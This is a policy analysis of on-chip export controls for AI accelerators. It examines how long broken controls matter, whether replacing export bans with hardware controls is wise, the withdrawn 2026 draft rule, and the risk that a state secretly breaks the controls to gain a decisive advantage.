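Once smugglers can exploit a flaw, a repair mostly protects chips that haven't shipped yet. Suppose a smuggling ring diverts 2,000 chips a month and knows of a firmware flaw that lets it break the control. If the factory starts loading repaired firmware after three months, and blocks the old version on each chip before sale, the ring gets 6,000 more chips with the flaw. If the repair needs new silicon and takes two years, the ring gets 48,000.

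### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

Suppose every chip sold before a repair stays broken, and every chip sold afterwards holds. If the world's installed computing power doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

share of computing power in broken chips = 0.5 to the power of (*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of ten months, the total doubles three times in 30 months, so the old chips are one eighth of it, or 12.5 percent.

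A doubling time of ten months matches an older estimate by Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The same data show an older generation's share of that total shrinking as new chips were added. At the start of 2023, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020, had 86 percent of the computing power of all the company's AI chips. By the last quarter of 2024 it had 21 percent, although the total power of the Ampere chips had barely changed.

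The latest figure is a little faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the installed total grew even faster in 2025, when it tripled, equivalent to doubling every 7.6 months.

| Doubling time of total computing power | Old chips' share after 12 months | After 30 months | After 48 months |
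|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months (installed total in 2025) | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| 9 months (sales since 2024) | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10 months (older estimate) | 44% | 12.5% | 4% |
| 24 months (invented slowdown) | 71% | 42% | 25% |

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. A treaty that limited chip production would slow growth much more, and chips with broken controls would then keep most of their share of total computing power for years.

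The months in the table run from the sale of the first repaired chips. If the attack becomes known today and new silicon takes 24 months, the installed total, doubling every nine months, grows more than sixfold in the meantime, and all the chips added in that time have the weakness. Broken chips' share of the total would fall to 10 percent only after 54 months. If a state keeps its method secret, nobody starts work on a repair, and the weakness lasts until a new chip model happens to remove it.

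### Why a shrinking share can still be dangerous

A falling share matters most in a race, where a country's position depends on how much computing power its rivals have, but some dangers depend on the absolute amount. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the rate assumed earlier for a 90-day run, 100,000 freed H100s could repeat that training run in about eight weeks, even after they had become a negligible share of the world's AI chips.

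Better algorithms let the same chips do more. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only part of this, since chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If new methods halved the computation needed for some dangerous task every year, then in three years 100,000 old chips could do what would take 800,000 of them today.

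New chips can also improve by more than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For that kind of work, old chips' share of total capacity may shrink faster than the table shows.

For a state cut off from new chips, the number of chips freed should be compared with the capacity of a single large data centre, not with the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Horinger therefore has the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s, so a state that freed 100,000 H100s would gain nearly as much capacity as Horinger has.

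In an invented example, a country has computing power equal to a million H100s, 30 percent of it in broken chips, and can increase its total by only 30 percent a year. After 30 months, the broken chips still provide about 16 percent of the country's computing power, though their share of the world's has fallen to a tenth of what it was. A country in this position would also keep its old chips running as long as possible. AI chips generally last several years, and many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

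Owners can also resell old chips. When a cloud company in a permitted country replaces its breakable chips, a smuggler may want to buy them, and might pay more for them than for newer chips with a working control. A regulator that relies on turnover would therefore need to track old chips until their owners destroy them.

### The plan for staged hardening

In January 2024, CNAS proposed stages running from firmware licences through tamper-evident hardware to what it calls "tamper-proofing", which would reduce the need for inspections. The Commerce Department could vary its export licences by country and by the device's security features, so that nobody would have to rely on a new feature in China before it had worked in easier places.

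Petrie estimated that engineers could build a trial version of the firmware licence in three months and a more robust one in six. The licence is probably simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because it doesn't require the chip to recognise what kind of work it is doing. The firmware and hardware versions could use the same licence files, so a regulator could set up one approval process and use it for both.

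CNAS estimated that the hardware work would take leading firms 18 months to four years, so if they had started at once, they would have finished between the middle of 2025 and the start of 2028. But the firms needed a reason to do the work. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department provide one, at no cost to the government, by promising them access to certain export markets in return for specified security features.

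Progress since then has been mostly in designs and in features that customers already wanted. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their tamper-proof enclosure and guarantee processor was feasible, but wrote that several technical problems remained. They noted that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. They also noted that Amazon was working on network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers. That June, the companion volume *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still listed a tamper-evident enclosure as a future project. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, called for a publicly backed research programme to develop such hardware.

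Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is the closest large-scale example of the first stage, but it checks the identity and location of chips and doesn't license them. If leading firms began the hardware work in January 2027 and CNAS's range was right, the first hardened chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. At the nine-month rate, they would provide 90 percent of the world's computing power 30 months later, between early 2031 and mid-2033.

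### Releasing an imperfect version or waiting

Waiting for a strong control means that many chips will be sold without any. If the wait is three years and total computing power doubles every nine months, the total grows sixteenfold, and 94 percent of the final amount will have been sold during the wait. A firmware licence can be added to some of those chips later, but only if their owners install the update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of easier approval for future purchases, which would persuade most cloud companies but no smugglers.

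Releasing the control early also exposes mistakes while less depends on it. Petrie wants researchers with no ties to the manufacturers to test the design, and anyone who privately reports a flaw to receive a bounty. The results would be least informative about attacks by states, which would rather keep a flaw secret than claim the bounty.

The argument for waiting is that early release also teaches attackers, who get chips to practise on and may discover methods that still work on the stronger version. Suppose a weak control would stop half of smuggled computing power for three years, equivalent to 1.5 years of complete protection, and the strong control that follows would stop 90 percent for six years, equivalent to 5.4. If the attackers' practice shortens those six years by one, early release loses 0.9 years of complete protection, less than the 1.5 it gains, and is still worthwhile. If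 practice shortens them by two, early release loses 1.8 and waiting would have been better. The break-even point is 20 months.

This calculation counts every year equally. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within three years should give the early years more weight, because a strong control that arrives afterwards would be little use. Anyone who expects the danger later has more reason to protect the strong version.

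Designers can make attackers' experience less useful by changing the security-critical parts between versions. An attacker who has practised on a firmware licence learns little about a new enclosure, but a great deal about the next version of the licence if it reuses the same code. Much of this learning will happen anyway, since anyone who buys an H100 can already study its secure boot and attestation. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's chips, which would give defenders some of the benefits of testing before any government relied on those features.

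CNAS also points out that a government could require the features now and leave them switched off until it needed them. Chips sold in the meantime would at least be able to accept a licence. However, owners would have years to study the dormant control, and the manufacturer would learn little about how it behaved in daily use until someone first switched it on in an emergency.

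## Controls added to an export ban, and controls that replace one

A hardware control can be good enough to add to an export ban but far too weak to replace one. If the ban stays in place, releasing an imperfect control early is much less risky, because when the control fails, evaders still have only the chips they managed to smuggle. But if officials let a buyer import chips because they carry the control, and the control fails, that buyer will have chips it would not otherwise have had.

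### One control, used in two ways

Suppose a control keeps chips out of large training clusters, and the importing country has a 20 percent chance of finding a product-wide break. Smugglers bring in 20,000 chips despite the ban. If the exporter allows sales, the country buys another 200,000. The table shows how many chips the country could use for a training run the exporter wants to prevent.

| Policy | If the control holds | If it fails | Average |
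|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no control | – | – | 20,000 |
| Ban plus the control | 0 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Sales of chips that carry the control | 0 | 220,000 | 44,000 |
| Sales, no control | – | – | 220,000 |

Adding the control to the ban cuts the average from 20,000 chips to 4,000, and if the control fails, the exporter is no worse off than with the ban alone. Replacing the ban with the control raises the average to 44,000. An official might still approve the sales, because four times out of five they turn out better than the ban alone.

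However, an exporter could also keep the ban and add the control. Selling the chips instead would put eleven times as many at risk, so the chance of failure would have to drop from 20 percent to about 1.8 percent to keep the average at 4,000. If it stayed at 20 percent, the country would have an average of 40,000 more chips for the forbidden run, and the exporter's companies would earn $6 billion from the sales at the illustrative price of $30,000 a chip.

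The last row matters if the government has already decided to sell. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let China buy Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chips, but security requirements then held up the shipments, according to Alper and Nellis. A control on chips that would be sold anyway is an added safeguard rather than a replacement for a ban, and in the example it reduces the average from 220,000 to 44,000.

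Supporters of sales can also argue that the buyer would otherwise make its own chips, which would carry no foreign control. If imports displaced more than 40,000 equally good domestic chips, selling would work better than the ban plus the control. This seems unlikely for China at present. By the CAIS Action Fund's figures, each year Huawei can make only about one AI chip for every nine Nvidia H20s that Chinese customers want, so it could probably sell all its chips even if imports rose.

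### Who proposes replacement

When the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it asked for hardware that could limit the training of large, dangerous AI models, and wrote that such chips "could then be exempted" from certain controls. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper that proposed offline licensing, took up that aim, though its authors expected such mechanisms to complement export controls, not replace all of them.

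CNAS gives the main argument for replacing an export ban with hardware controls. Officials can't see who has a chip after export, so they restrict whole countries, including many harmless customers. That encourages foreign companies to make their products without American suppliers. As algorithms improve, building a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so the restrictions must keep expanding. A control that distinguished harmless uses from dangerous ones could let officials restrict only the dangerous ones.

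In January 2024 CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments" to chip companies that built in specified security features. The department could promise not to extend export controls to more countries, to stop presuming that it would refuse exports to lower-risk customers in China, or to move towards narrower controls on particular uses and users. The promise about China is the clearest case of controls replacing a ban, because it would allow exports that the existing rules would probably block.

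The idea comes from binding contracts in which governments guarantee a market for a product that does not exist yet, such as a new vaccine. A firm promise gives chipmakers a reason to invest but makes it harder for the government to change its mind. A security feature can also pass every test and then fail after the buyer has received 200,000 chips, whereas a vaccine that fails its trials never reaches the market.

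The government could require that the chips be delivered in batches and reserve the right to stop sales if the buyer breaks the controls. If the buyer received 20,000 chips a quarter and the government learned of a break after three quarters, the buyer would have 60,000 chips instead of 200,000. This helps against a company whose attack is discovered quickly, but a state that kept its method secret until the last batch arrived would still have all 200,000.

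CNAS does not propose relying on today's hardware to justify exemptions, and expects tamper resistance to be crucial when officials decide which chips to exempt. It also says that an enclosure can be useful without being tamper-proof, since the expense of an attack or the risk of destroying the chip may be a strong deterrent. That is a good argument for putting enclosures on chips that might be smuggled, but a weaker one for selling 200,000 chips to a government that wants to remove their controls, because an attack that destroyed one in ten would still leave it with 180,000.

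The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a more ambitious proposal by Ammann and Dalrymple. They would combine an anti-tamper enclosure with a guarantee processor, and export the chips alongside AI models that run only on such hardware. The processor could prove how much computation a training run had used, or block runs above a threshold unless the owner had a licence. Ammann and Dalrymple think this would make it feasible to export AI chips broadly.

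The technology has been compared to the odometer, which lets sellers of used cars prove how far a car has been driven. Odometers are useful even though people wind some of them back, because each fraud costs one buyer only part of the price of one car. But a single method of breaking the controls on an exported AI chip could remove them from every such chip the importing country had bought, and might also expose the AI models that came with the chips.

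The hardware does not exist yet. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a working prototype that industry would then have to turn into a product. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. The proposal therefore justifies funding the research but not yet relaxing any export rule.

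### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered letting a technical control replace an export licence, but only for small shipments. Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported, from a document they had seen, that even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence under the draft. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented them from being linked to others in a cluster.

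Under the draft, larger purchases would depend on governments instead of software. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the US government. Installations of up to 200,000 chips might also need visits from US export control officials. Above that, the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

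The limit on cluster size would have made a weak control easier to accept. At the rate used earlier, 1,000 H100s would need about 15 years to repeat the training run for Grok 4. If buyers at 100 sites all removed the software and brought their chips together, they could repeat the run in about eight weeks. But the exporter's monitoring might detect the chips being moved, so the monitoring matters at least as much as the limit on cluster size.

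CNAS describes a hardware version of the limit, called bandwidth bottlenecking, in which a chip communicates at high speed with only a set number of others. The exporter can change that number as training methods change. Tamper-resistant hardware would be harder to get around than software the buyer has agreed to run. Under either version, a buyer could still run an existing model on a small cluster, and training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken both.

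The draft would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The monitoring and software would therefore have been a new burden for a small buyer in a country that had not needed a licence, but they would have replaced the review that an official would otherwise have had to do under the new rule.

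Saif Khan, a former national security official now at IFP, told Reuters that the plan could help prevent chip diversion to China, but that its worldwide licence requirements were too broad and might serve mainly as leverage over allies. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) criticised it as "diffusion 2.0", a reference to the global licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025.

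The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after notice of it appeared on a government website, so the exemption was never tested. Freifeld, also of Reuters, quotes a US official who said it "was always a draft", and a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration.

The rule that took effect in November 2026 relied on exemptions that depend on who is buying rather than on what the manufacturer has built into the chip. It added licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Certain buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt. Holland & Knight reports another new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions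 that involve only preapproved organisations.

### Starting from the threat

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, urged policymakers in 2024 to identify the threat first, then decide what assurance they need, and only then choose a mechanism. He also wanted them to ask what the mechanism adds to an outright ban.

A location check can assure an exporter that chips sold to a reseller in Malaysia are still there and have not been sent on to China. It does not help if a Chinese company rents the chips where they are, because the exporter then needs to know who the data centre's customers are. An official who relaxed every rule for chips that carried a location check would therefore leave open the rental route that the November rule was meant to close.

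If a ban kept every chip out of a country, replacing it with controlled sales would not make the exporter safer unless those sales displaced the country's own chips. The benefits would be revenue, better relations with the buyer's government, and useful work done on the chips. Most bans leak, so a control can also improve security by making smuggled chips less useful, but the exporter can get that benefit while keeping the ban.

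CNAS proposes something similar for its market commitments. The Commerce Department would work out the required features by studying the likely attackers in each export setting, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. So a feature strong enough for a cloud company in Singapore would not automatically qualify a chip for sale in China.

### When an addition becomes a replacement

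A control can begin as an extra precaution and gradually replace other rules. CNAS's staged plan starts with firmware licences on exports that the United States has already decided to allow, and stronger versions could later justify looser rules. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would also start as an addition to existing rules, but officials might later cite them as a reason to allow more sales.

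It is sometimes hard to tell whether a policy adds controls to an export ban or replaces the ban with them. In December 2024, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, and the Commerce Department presumed that it would approve. CNAS suggested keeping that presumption for chips with secure location verification and presuming refusal for chips without it. This was stricter than the rules at the time.

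But CNAS also expected that countries where smuggling had occurred might soon face harsher restrictions, and it wanted the department to promise to exempt chips with the right features. If the department would otherwise have imposed those restrictions on the chips, the location check would replace them, even though no official had relaxed an existing rule. If the department had made this promise about Malaysia in 2024, for example, it might have had to exempt some chips from the licence requirement it introduced in November 2026. If the location checks had then failed, shipments that a licence officer would have stopped could have gone through.

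Officials may also relax other rules because nobody seems to have broken the control. Three years without a known break would be only weak evidence that the control is strong. If the chance of a break were 20 percent a year, three years would still pass without one about half the time, compared with 86 percent of the time if the chance were 5 percent a year. The evidence is weaker still if a state could have kept a break secret.

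Those years would also have tested the control while few chips depended on it. In the earlier cost formula, $50 million of research for an attack comes to $2,500 a chip if the country has 20,000 smuggled chips. If officials then allow 200,000 sales, the same research comes to about $230 a chip. The record from the years of the ban would therefore make the control look safer than it would be after the change.

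Even without new sales, officials who trust the control may neglect other enforcement. If they cut inspections and smuggling doubled to 40,000 chips, the average number of usable chips in the example would be 8,000, still well below the 20,000 under the ban alone. But if the control failed, the country would have 40,000 usable chips, twice as many as without the control.

A government can guard against this by treating each relaxation as a new decision, having people try to break the control each time, and setting a date when the relaxation expires unless officials renew it. It can also limit how many chips it sells. With a 20 percent chance of failure and 20,000 smuggled chips, it could sell up to 80,000 before the average number of usable chips exceeded that under a ban with no control. A failure would still give the country 100,000 usable chips, so a government that could not tolerate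 that outcome would need a much lower limit.

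## The argument that a breakable control invites a decisive break

A cap on sales limits how many chips a state could unlock if a control failed. A stronger objection is that the control itself gives a powerful state a reason to prepare an attack on it, which the state will use when an advantage in AI matters most. If so, a government might do better with no control than with one that stops most smugglers.

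A state achieves a decisive break if it defeats an on-chip control on enough chips, and quickly or secretly enough, to gain a lasting advantage. To show that a breakable control invites this, someone has to defend five claims:

1. A top power, such as the United States or China, can break the control.
2. The break frees enough chips to matter.
3. The control draws an effort to break it that would not otherwise exist.
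4. Other countries do not notice the break, or cannot respond in time.
5. Those countries end up worse off than if they had never had the control.

The argument works only if all five of its claims are true, so it can be unlikely even when each claim sounds likely. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think the whole argument is only about 33 percent likely.

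### Who makes the argument

The five-step version is a reconstruction. Several authors have published parts of it, but apparently none has published the whole.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that secret evasion could bring a large economic or military advantage, so protection against tampering may need "an unusually high level of reliability". They also warn that attackers would take much more interest in a chip's existing security components if governments used them for enforcement. They conclude that engineers should test these components rigorously and add several kinds of protection, not that a breakable control is worse than none.

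*Memo* (2024), a short proposal for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, sets the strictest requirement. Its design would leave "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the chip. It argues that developers and governments will keep racing unless each is confident that nobody else can break the rules, and that punishing a violator afterwards may be useless if the violation has already caused a catastrophe. This supports the claim that a response could come too late, but the proposal does not argue that a weaker control would provoke an attack.

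The closest published version of the argument is in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They argue that if chips enforced an agreement between states, a state that found a reliable way around the enforcement would gain a strong advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie hope that an attacker would have to alter chips slowly and by hand, but they find it hard to rule out a firmware flaw that would let a state remove the restrictions from large numbers of chips very quickly. They think this possibility may make states less willing to sign.

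They still believe such agreements could last. The claims with the least published support are therefore that a control creates an effort that would not otherwise exist, and that its failure leaves other countries worse off than if there had been no control.

Other authors disagree with the strict standard. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that even adversaries using governed chips would have to work within limits built into the hardware, but this is true only while they cannot remove those limits. Petrie and Aarne do not require perfect security, only that breaking the control should cost more than it is worth "for most actors in most circumstances". However, the strict argument is about one of the few other actors, in unusual circumstances, and their standard does not cover that case.

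Petrie and Aarne compare their standard with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations more costly despite imperfect verification. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

### Can a top power free enough chips?

A government considering an early version of a control should assume that a top power can break it. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states", but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

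Some attacks are also becoming easier. O'Gara and colleagues report falling prices for scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them. Chipmakers use similar methods to find faults in their products. So a country that builds up its chip industry also trains people and buys machines that could help it attack foreign chips.

A state may also try to weaken a control before anyone builds it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately put subtle weaknesses in two US encryption standards. One of their remedies is for two rival blocs to build the enclosures for each other's chips, so that each has a reason to build enclosures the other cannot open. They think designers and inspectors could reach a very high degree of assurance given enough time. The claim that a top power can break the control may therefore not hold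 for later versions.

How many chips a state has to free depends on what the control is supposed to prevent.

| What the control is supposed to prevent | Chips the state must break into |
|---|---|
| A large forbidden training run | Usually many thousands |
| Joining several small clusters into a large one | Perhaps a few in each cluster |
| Small-scale use of an AI model without its safeguards | A few |
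| Copying a protected AI model | Possibly one |

The numbers in the second row are small because rules that limit cluster size have a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues point out that several clusters can train copies of the same model on different data. A few compromised devices could then pass averaged updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

Suppose a country has 100 permitted clusters of 1,000 chips each, and altering a chip costs $1 million. Breaking the controls on all 100,000 chips would cost $100 billion. If one altered chip in each cluster were enough to bridge them, the country would pay only $100 million. The training run would probably be slower, since so much data would have to pass through so few chips, and the country might need more than one bridge per cluster. But a very high cost per chip would no longer protect against a large training run. An operating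 licence on every chip avoids this weakness, because each chip would still need permission to work.

An AI model locked inside exported chips is even more exposed, because a state that extracts it from one chip can copy it to chips that have no controls. The damage depends on how long the model remains valuable.

Designers can make a single break less useful. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that a flaw in one design affects only a fraction of all chips. If a country had 100,000 chips split equally among five designs, a flaw in one design would free 20,000 of them from the control. The country could try to get around this by buying only the design it expected to be able to break, so the exporter would have to control the mix.

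O'Gara and colleagues also see a benefit in the short life of AI chips. They estimate that a chip lasts about three years and that a new generation arrives perhaps every two. If each generation repairs the previous one's flaws, attackers have to start again. This works best against an attacker that needs more than two years to find a flaw. A laboratory that finds one in six months could exploit it for most of that generation's life.

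### Does the control provoke the attack?

A control on most of the world's advanced chips would be a tempting target because one research project could defeat it on all of them. If a state spends $1 billion to find a flaw that affects a million of its chips, the research costs $1,000 a chip. If those chips have five different designs, each needing its own $1 billion project, the research costs $5,000 a chip. A common standard makes a control easier to inspect and cheaper to build, but it also makes a break more valuable.

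However, a state attacks the control only because it wants more computing power, which it can also get in other ways.

| Route to more computing power | Must the state break a control? | What limits this route |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggle older chips without controls | No | The supply eventually runs out |
| Smuggle new chips with operating licences | Yes | The cost and speed of the attack |
| Rent chips abroad | No | The data centre's owner can identify the customer and end the contract |
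| Make chips at home | No | Factory capacity and the quality of the chips |

Cheap alternatives to breaking the control reduce the incentive to attack it, but they are less useful for a secret military project or a sudden emergency. A foreign data centre could stop serving the state in a crisis, and a new chip factory would take years to build. A government might therefore use these alternatives for its companies while paying a small laboratory to develop a way to break the control.

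Smuggling may also stop being an alternative to breaking the control. As older chips wear out, a larger share of smuggled chips will carry licences, so each successful smuggler will increase what the state's laboratory can gain by breaking the control. The state could therefore put little effort into breaking it in the first year and much more in the fifth.

A state may also study the chips for reasons unrelated to the control. The same security functions protect AI models and customers' data, so an intelligence service that wants to steal models already has a reason to look for flaws. GCHQ, for example, stole SIM card keys to help it eavesdrop. If a service found a flaw this way, supporters of the control could correctly say that the control had not provoked the research, but the flaw would still endanger a country that relied on the control.

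There is little direct evidence of how a top power would react to a mandatory control. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that mechanisms for enforcing rules on chips are still largely policy proposals, so states have had few to attack. A state would also keep any attack programme secret. In the clearest public reaction so far, Chinese officials alleged that an Nvidia chip had tracking and remote shutdown functions.

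### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions (Caixin's *CX Briefing*, 2025). The Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

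The regulator was worried about a "backdoor", a hidden way for someone other than the owner to enter or control a device. In a statement quoted by TRT World, it referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Caixin reports that the regulator asserted the H20 had such functions. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) describes them only as alleged, and says the regulator asked Nvidia for supporting materials.

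An Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company's chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then published a longer answer by 6 August, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

That answer, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposes adding such functions in future. Reber argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it would create a single point of failure that the owner could not remove. He cites the Clipper chip, whose government backdoor had serious flaws and made users trust the product less. He does not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to use.

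Nvidia has a commercial interest in this dispute, since it wants to sell chips in China and would have to build any control that Congress required. Reber's argument is still strong against a secret switch that one organisation could use to stop every chip, but it is weaker against an operating licence that the owner knows about and that several independent parties must sign. Even with such a licence, a failure at the issuer could stop honest owners' chips.

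Reber is also mainly concerned about outsiders turning off an owner's chips, whereas the strict argument is about an owner removing the control. The Clipper chip offers some support for the claim that a mandatory control attracts attackers, because Matt Blaze soon found a way around it. But he was not working in a state laboratory preparing for a crisis.

Nvidia's denial might not reassure a buyer worried about tracking, because it concerned remote access and control rather than location. Kellerman writes that the company has confirmed that its chips can collect and transmit location data. Nvidia has since required some foreign cloud companies to use its location-checking software, so those companies must consent to it if they want to do business with Nvidia.

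### Refusing to buy and trying to break

The Chinese regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and documents, which is not an attempt to defeat a control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The obvious threat was to Nvidia's sales. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports warnings from Chinese experts that Nvidia's business would be badly damaged worldwide if backdoor risks were confirmed.

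Refusing to buy has almost the opposite effect on the danger of a decisive break. If a country buys 50,000 controlled chips instead of 200,000, a break can free only 50,000. The control still has drawbacks in this case. The exporter's companies lose $4.5 billion in sales, at the illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, and the exporter has less influence over the buyer, which will probably make more chips at home.

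The dispute also weakens the prediction in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that manufacturers that build auditable controls into their chips will gain access to more markets. China objected on the mere suspicion of a control. An auditable design might help because buyers could check what the control does, which is why Petrie and colleagues want flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to be fully open source. But inspecting the chip would not remove China's objection to a licence that the United States could refuse to renew.

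Kellerman sees location tracking and remote shutdown as an enormous transfer of power to the United States, and asks whether other countries would accept it. Europe is already trying to depend less on American technology. The European Union's Chips Act commits €43 billion to help raise Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 percent by 2030. Kellerman cites estimates that the share will reach only 11.7 percent.

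That slow progress suggests that many governments could not quickly replace imported chips, even if they disliked the controls. A state that needs the chips and fears that a foreign government will turn them off has more reason to prepare a way to break the controls than a state that can refuse to buy the chips. The dependent state might even regard breaking the controls as self-defence, and keep the method ready without planning to violate any agreement.

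Suspicion alone can lead a government to do some of the research needed to break a control. To find out whether a chip contains a hidden switch, the government has to open it, study its circuits and examine its firmware, as an attacker would. A manufacturer therefore cannot prevent this research by leaving out the control, although the government's laboratory will then find nothing to disable.

### When a broken control is worse than none

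Whether other countries can respond in time depends on the breakout time and on whether they can quickly use their own chips.

Suppose two countries have 100,000 chips each and have agreed to limit them with operating licences. Without valid licences, the chips run at 1 percent of full speed. If the licences expire in a crisis and one country has secretly broken the control on its own chips, those chips do a hundred times as much work as the other country's. With no on-chip controls, the two countries would have had equal computing power.

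The other country might not be able to lift the limits on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss arrangements in which every major state must approve updates to the rules on the chips, and they warn that a state could hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. A state that had already broken its own controls would lose little by refusing, since its chips would keep running while other states' chips stayed limited.

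Governments could avoid this problem by letting each country release its own chips from the control after giving public notice. A country that detected a break could then respond within days. But any country could leave the agreement the same way, so the other countries would get warning of a violation, but the control would not prevent it.

An attacker might also use the control itself to disrupt or sabotage chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that an organisation with power over many AI chips would become a target for people who wanted to disrupt legitimate work. If chips ran on 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, an attacker who stopped renewals would halt half of them within 45 days. Petrie and Aarne worry that states could hide sabotage functions in the control, triggered by a signal or a timer. A subtler function might introduce small errors into a rival's work, much as the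 Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's centrifuges.

These dangers are greatest if a country puts the controls on its own chips. If the United States required licences only for chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, an attack on the issuer would not affect American data centres. The claim that a failed control is worse than none is also weak when the licence is added to an export ban, but much stronger when countries have sold more chips or limited their own because they trusted the control.

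### The break-even test

A government can compare the everyday benefit of a control with the danger of a decisive break. Let *B* be the benefit of stopping smugglers, firms and lesser states, and *C* the cost of building and running the control. Let *H* be the added harm from a decisive break, compared with having no control, and *p* the added chance of such a break. Deploying the control pays when

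*B* − *C* > *p* × *H*, or *p* < (*B* − *C*)/*H*

Suppose the benefit is 10, the cost is 2 and the harm from a decisive break is 40, all in the same units. The control is worth deploying as long as the added chance of such a break is below (10 − 2)/40, or 20 percent.

Only the chance added by the control counts, because a state might gain the same advantage even if there were no control, for instance by hiding a data centre full of smuggled chips. If the state's total chance of gaining the advantage were 10 percent without the control and 25 percent with it, the control would add 15 percentage points, which is still below the limit.

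The next table shows how the limit moves when one of the other figures changes.

| What changes | Benefit | Cost | Added harm | Highest acceptable added chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 40 | 20% |
| Smugglers and firms find easy ways around the control | 5 | 2 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Many buyers refuse the chips | 10 | 6 | 40 | 10% |
| Rivals cannot release their own chips | 10 | 2 | 80 | 10% |
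| The export ban stays in place | 10 | 2 | 10 | 80% |

If the added harm is below 8, the control is worth deploying even if a top power is certain to break it. Supporters therefore have the easiest case when the control is added to a ban, because they can concede that a state will break it. If the control replaces the ban, they must show that a break is unlikely or that other countries could respond to it, which is much harder.

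A supporter and a sceptic can divide their disagreement over the chance of a break in the same way. In this invented example, each estimates how likely every step is, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Both assume that the state could not gain the same advantage by another route.

| Step | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| The state makes a serious attempt | 40% | 80% |
| The attempt finds a way to break the control | 60% | 80% |
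| The break frees enough chips | 50% | 80% |
| Others do not notice, or respond too late | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of a decisive break | 6% | 36% |

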